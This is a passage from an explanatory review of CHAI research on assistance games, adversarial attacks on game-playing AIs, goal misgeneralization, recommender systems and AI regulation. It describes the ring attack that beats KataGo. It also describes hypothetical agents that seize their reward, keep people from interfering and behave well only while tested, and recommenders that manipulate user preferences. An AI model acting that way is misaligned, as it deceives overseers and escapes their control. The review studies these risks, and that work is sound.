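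A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at the task. It had to use the same noisy reward to learn both how to guess the plan and how to act on its guess. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. The table compares AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, a method similar to an early stage of chatbot training. The first two columns of figures come from tests with a simulated builder, and the ratings come from real players.

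| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share of house built by the assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Players were impressed by how the assistant responded to correction. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others like them. In one variant of the standard algorithm, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, instead of having it share the player's reward. They noted that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

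These results largely answer the complaint about size, at least for tasks with a clear score, but they do much less to address misplaced certainty. The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person based on 18 building sessions by five people, and they stress that an assistant with a poor model of people could do badly with real ones. The game has no off switch, so the experiment couldn't test whether the assistant would accept one. The researchers also didn't compare their method with full RLHF, which is hard to apply when a second player is acting at the same time.

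Theorists were still working on the general problem in July 2026. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes AssistanceZero as effective in practice but not guaranteed to play optimally, and proposes learning methods for a subclass of assistance games called communication games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution that a robot can compute as it works, but only for problems where one step can resolve its uncertainty.

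Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots this way. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, the assistant would have to find out what the task was, and another model would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions and less reason to bluff, since the user wouldn't be the one judging it. But the assistant would be learning what people want from a language model's imitation of them.

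## What other research directions do they show?

A machine with the right goal can still fail if its skill collapses in a situation its training didn't cover. Two of the best-known papers on CHAI's news page test game-playing programs for such failures. Other items cover social media, how governments should regulate AI, and machines that work alongside people.

### Beating strong programs with bad play

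Most earlier attacks on AI systems altered the input directly, for instance by adding noise to an image. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do similar damage just by behaving oddly in front of the system, as a pedestrian might in front of a driverless car. They attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself.

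The attack depends on the victim having stopped learning. Let T(s, a, v) be the probabilities of what happens next when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v in situation s. If the victim's behavior is fixed, the attacker can average over v, so these probabilities depend only on s and a. The attacker then faces an ordinary one-player problem, which reinforcement learning can solve without access to the victim's inner workings.

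In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker won 86%, with less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up, but crumpled to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner played badly. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78%. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically getting in its way. Unusual behavior alone wasn't enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

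Those robots were not especially good at their games, which left open whether a strong program would have the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones, and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and gets stronger as it searches more positions.

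The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but only when KataGo did little or no searching. After blocking that trick, they trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as it took to train KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

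A person can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone.

In CHAI's 2023 progress report, Russell took the result to show that such programs "do not really 'understand' Go in the traditional sense". Whether he is right depends on what one means by understanding, but it is hard to dispute the narrower lesson that a program's record against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to its worst case. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it, yet as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

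KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with a ring. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. Several of the researchers, including the former CHAI student Adam Gleave, worked at the research organization FAR.AI. In the games below, the defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move.

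| Defense | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made examples of the ring attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some version of the ring. The two kinds of extra training probably helped, since undefended KataGo had lost 82% of games even when it searched a million positions. They also increased the computing power an attack needed. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The third result suggests that self-play, or deep learning in general, is a more likely cause than the network's design.

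Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times what it took to defend against them. They did not test methods that train a program against a varied population of opponents, so their results are stronger evidence against self-play than against Go programs in general.

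### Teammates who expect a copy of themselves

Self-play causes a different problem when the other player is a teammate, because a teammate's mistake hurts both players, while an opponent's mistake helps the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program plans on getting 3 points and gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, a human mistake leaves it with 1 point instead of the 8 it planned on.

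They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained a program to cook alongside the imitation and compared it with two programs that had cooked only with other programs.

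Sixty people recruited online each played with one of the three. The program that had trained with the imitation scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top pot and waited for its soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, programs trained without human data tended to stick to one direction around a loop and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

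The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the awkward programs, which the imitation couldn't do. The imitation also behaved erratically, so training with it may have helped by preparing the program for a wider range of situations, whether or not the imitation resembled a human. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because a program trained with a varied group of partners had the same trouble as the self-play one. But they trained a separate program for each kitchen, and they accept that much more varied training might recover most of the lost performance. So the study is good evidence that even a crude model of people helps, but it gives less support to the idea that nothing else would.

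### When to ask for help

A system that can't handle a situation could hand over to someone more capable, if it could tell that it needed help. Recognizing this is especially hard with goal misgeneralization, where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin, and the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Their definition separates this from plain incompetence by comparing two explanations of a stretch of behavior, τ. One is that something pursuing a goal produced τ, which has probability p_agt(τ) after averaging over possible goals. The other is that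 a mechanism without a goal did, with probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix is easy for a designer who already knows the coin might move.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for a remedy that doesn't require such foresight. They let the CoinRun program ask for help from a mentor, a second program that had trained with the coin in random places. To decide when the program should ask, they tried five measures of how unsure it was about its next move, and all five worked better than never asking. However, the program mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle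 of the level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

The researchers next tried a detector for unusual situations, which did better. But asking for help at random, just as often, clearly beat the first five methods and roughly matched the detector. Random requests probably do well because some come early, before the program has run past the coin. In its announcement, CHAI answers "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can work. It concedes the methods' weaknesses but doesn't mention that random requests did about as well as the detector.

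To diagnose the failure, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the levels with moved coins, which wouldn't be possible in real use. The controller given the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the original program's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges. The original program had apparently never learned to represent the coin. This is a problem for CHAI's argument that an uncertain machine will defer to people, because a machine can't be uncertain about something it doesn't represent.

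The newest paper on the news page, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), presents a benchmark for this question. It has 19 environments: 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. At every step, a controller chooses whether a novice or an expert acts, so it must decide when to return control to the novice as well as when to give it to the expert. The controller's designers can use the novice and the training tasks, but not the expert or the unfamiliar test tasks.

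Help has a price. Each step that the expert takes earns

R(s, a) − α · R̄,

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how expensive help is. Suppose an expert usually earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 a step. With α at 0.5, each step of help costs 0.1, so leaving everything to the expert earns 5 points. With α at 1 it earns nothing. The final score combines results across a range of prices, since some users can spare an expert more easily than others.

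The designers also need a way to choose between controllers before the test. The researchers simulate the test on the training tasks, with the novice acting as the expert and an undertrained version of the novice acting as the novice. Of the 23 methods they compared, none came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking the expert for help at random, with a probability chosen through the simulation, was among the most successful. Controllers trained with the real expert on the test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

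Methods that used the rehearsal performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. That figure overstates how well the rehearsal works, because the researchers left out environments where they couldn't build a realistic one, and had seen it perform poorly in many of them. The rehearsal also requires knowing roughly how badly the novice will do on the new tasks. All the experts were programs, and the penalty for asking for help never changed within a task, whereas a real supervisor would mind a tenth interruption more than the first. The researchers later published the work in a journal as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

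### Social media

CHAI's interest in social media comes from the same worry about fixed objectives as its work on assistance games. Russell calls recommender systems, which choose what users see, some of the largest AI systems in use. One of the CHAI papers he lists, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Anca Dragan, addresses the danger that a system will change what users want, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. It proposes using records of past behavior to predict how a new system would change users' tastes, comparing this with how their tastes would have changed without its influence, and penalizing the system for the difference. In simulation, the penalized system avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. The comparison is harder outside a simulation, because nobody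 observes how a heavy user's tastes would have developed without recommendations.

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, has done much of the center's other work on the subject. According to CHAI, Stray and two co-authors argued in March 2022 that watching people's choices can't reveal what they want or what is best for them. If so, a platform needs other evidence, such as what people say when asked. Stray later worked with a CHAI intern on building alternatives to engagement into ranking systems, and gave a talk on keeping AI systems from accidentally escalating political conflict.

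Stray also took the argument to the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether a law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts also covers recommendations of those posts. Stray and others argued in a brief that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it used. They thought that singling out recommendation algorithms would discourage companies from developing better ones. Russell reports that the brief came up in oral argument. The Court disposed of the case in May 2023 without deciding what the law covers, so Russell overstates the outcome when he says the Court ultimately agreed that liability for users' speech was the wrong approach.

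The 2023 progress report says Russell was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament added the largest platforms' recommender systems to the high-risk list in its draft that year, but the final Act, passed in 2024, left them out.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a more practical attempt to change what platforms do. CHAI advertised $60,000 in prizes for better social media algorithms and extended the first deadline to 15 April 2024. A good test of the entries would help settle whether a feed can be better for people without driving them away, which neither Stray's arguments nor a simulation can do. But CHAI did not name a winner or report a result in any of the twenty-four items it posted afterward.

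### Governance, neutrality and extinction

In 2024 CHAI announced *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* in one sentence, which says that regulation should address the prospect of "AI systems that cannot be safely tested". Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell wrote the article for the journal *Science*. They were concerned with systems that plan over long periods to maximize a reward, and do so better than people can. Such a system might gain by taking control of its reward and keeping people from interfering. It would be dangerous to test a system by giving it a real chance to do this, but a safer test might prove nothing, because a capable system could recognize the test and behave well until it was over. The authors concluded that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable systems of this kind.

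The Go result partly supports their doubts about testing, since years of public play didn't expose KataGo's flaw. But KataGo wasn't hiding the flaw, and a determined search did find it. The proposal also depends on regulators recognizing a dangerous system before anyone builds it, which is difficult if they can't rely on tests.

*When Code Isn't Law* (2024), by Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Russell, covers a wider range of systems. Regulators can't inspect a neural network as they would an aircraft design, because the network's behavior emerges from training and isn't written down by anyone. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell still favored an expert agency that could license systems and intervene quickly, along with research into designs that can be proved safe. Russell made a similar case in his Senate testimony.

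Early in 2025 CHAI posted an item titled "A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI". It is a single sentence about the urgent need for such a definition and doesn't describe the definition. The need is real, because the obvious definitions conflict. If a chatbot gives every party equal space, it will mislead people where the evidence favors one side, but if it follows the evidence, it will seem biased to the other side.

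CHAI's longer-term research also shows a disagreement over how much to define. In 2020 CHAI announced *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES, by its research scientist Andrew Critch and David Krueger, whom CHAI later listed among its affiliates. The notice was brief and friendly, like those for other papers. Russell's program aims at AI that is provably beneficial, which requires defining what counts as a benefit and to whom. Critch and Krueger aimed more narrowly to prevent human extinction, which people can agree to oppose without agreeing on what is good. They assessed 29 areas of research by how much each might help. They also paid much attention to situations with many people and many AI systems, where the combined result could be a disaster even if every system served its own user faithfully. An assistance game with one person and one machine doesn't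 cover that danger. The two programs are compatible, but they would lead a young researcher to work on different problems.
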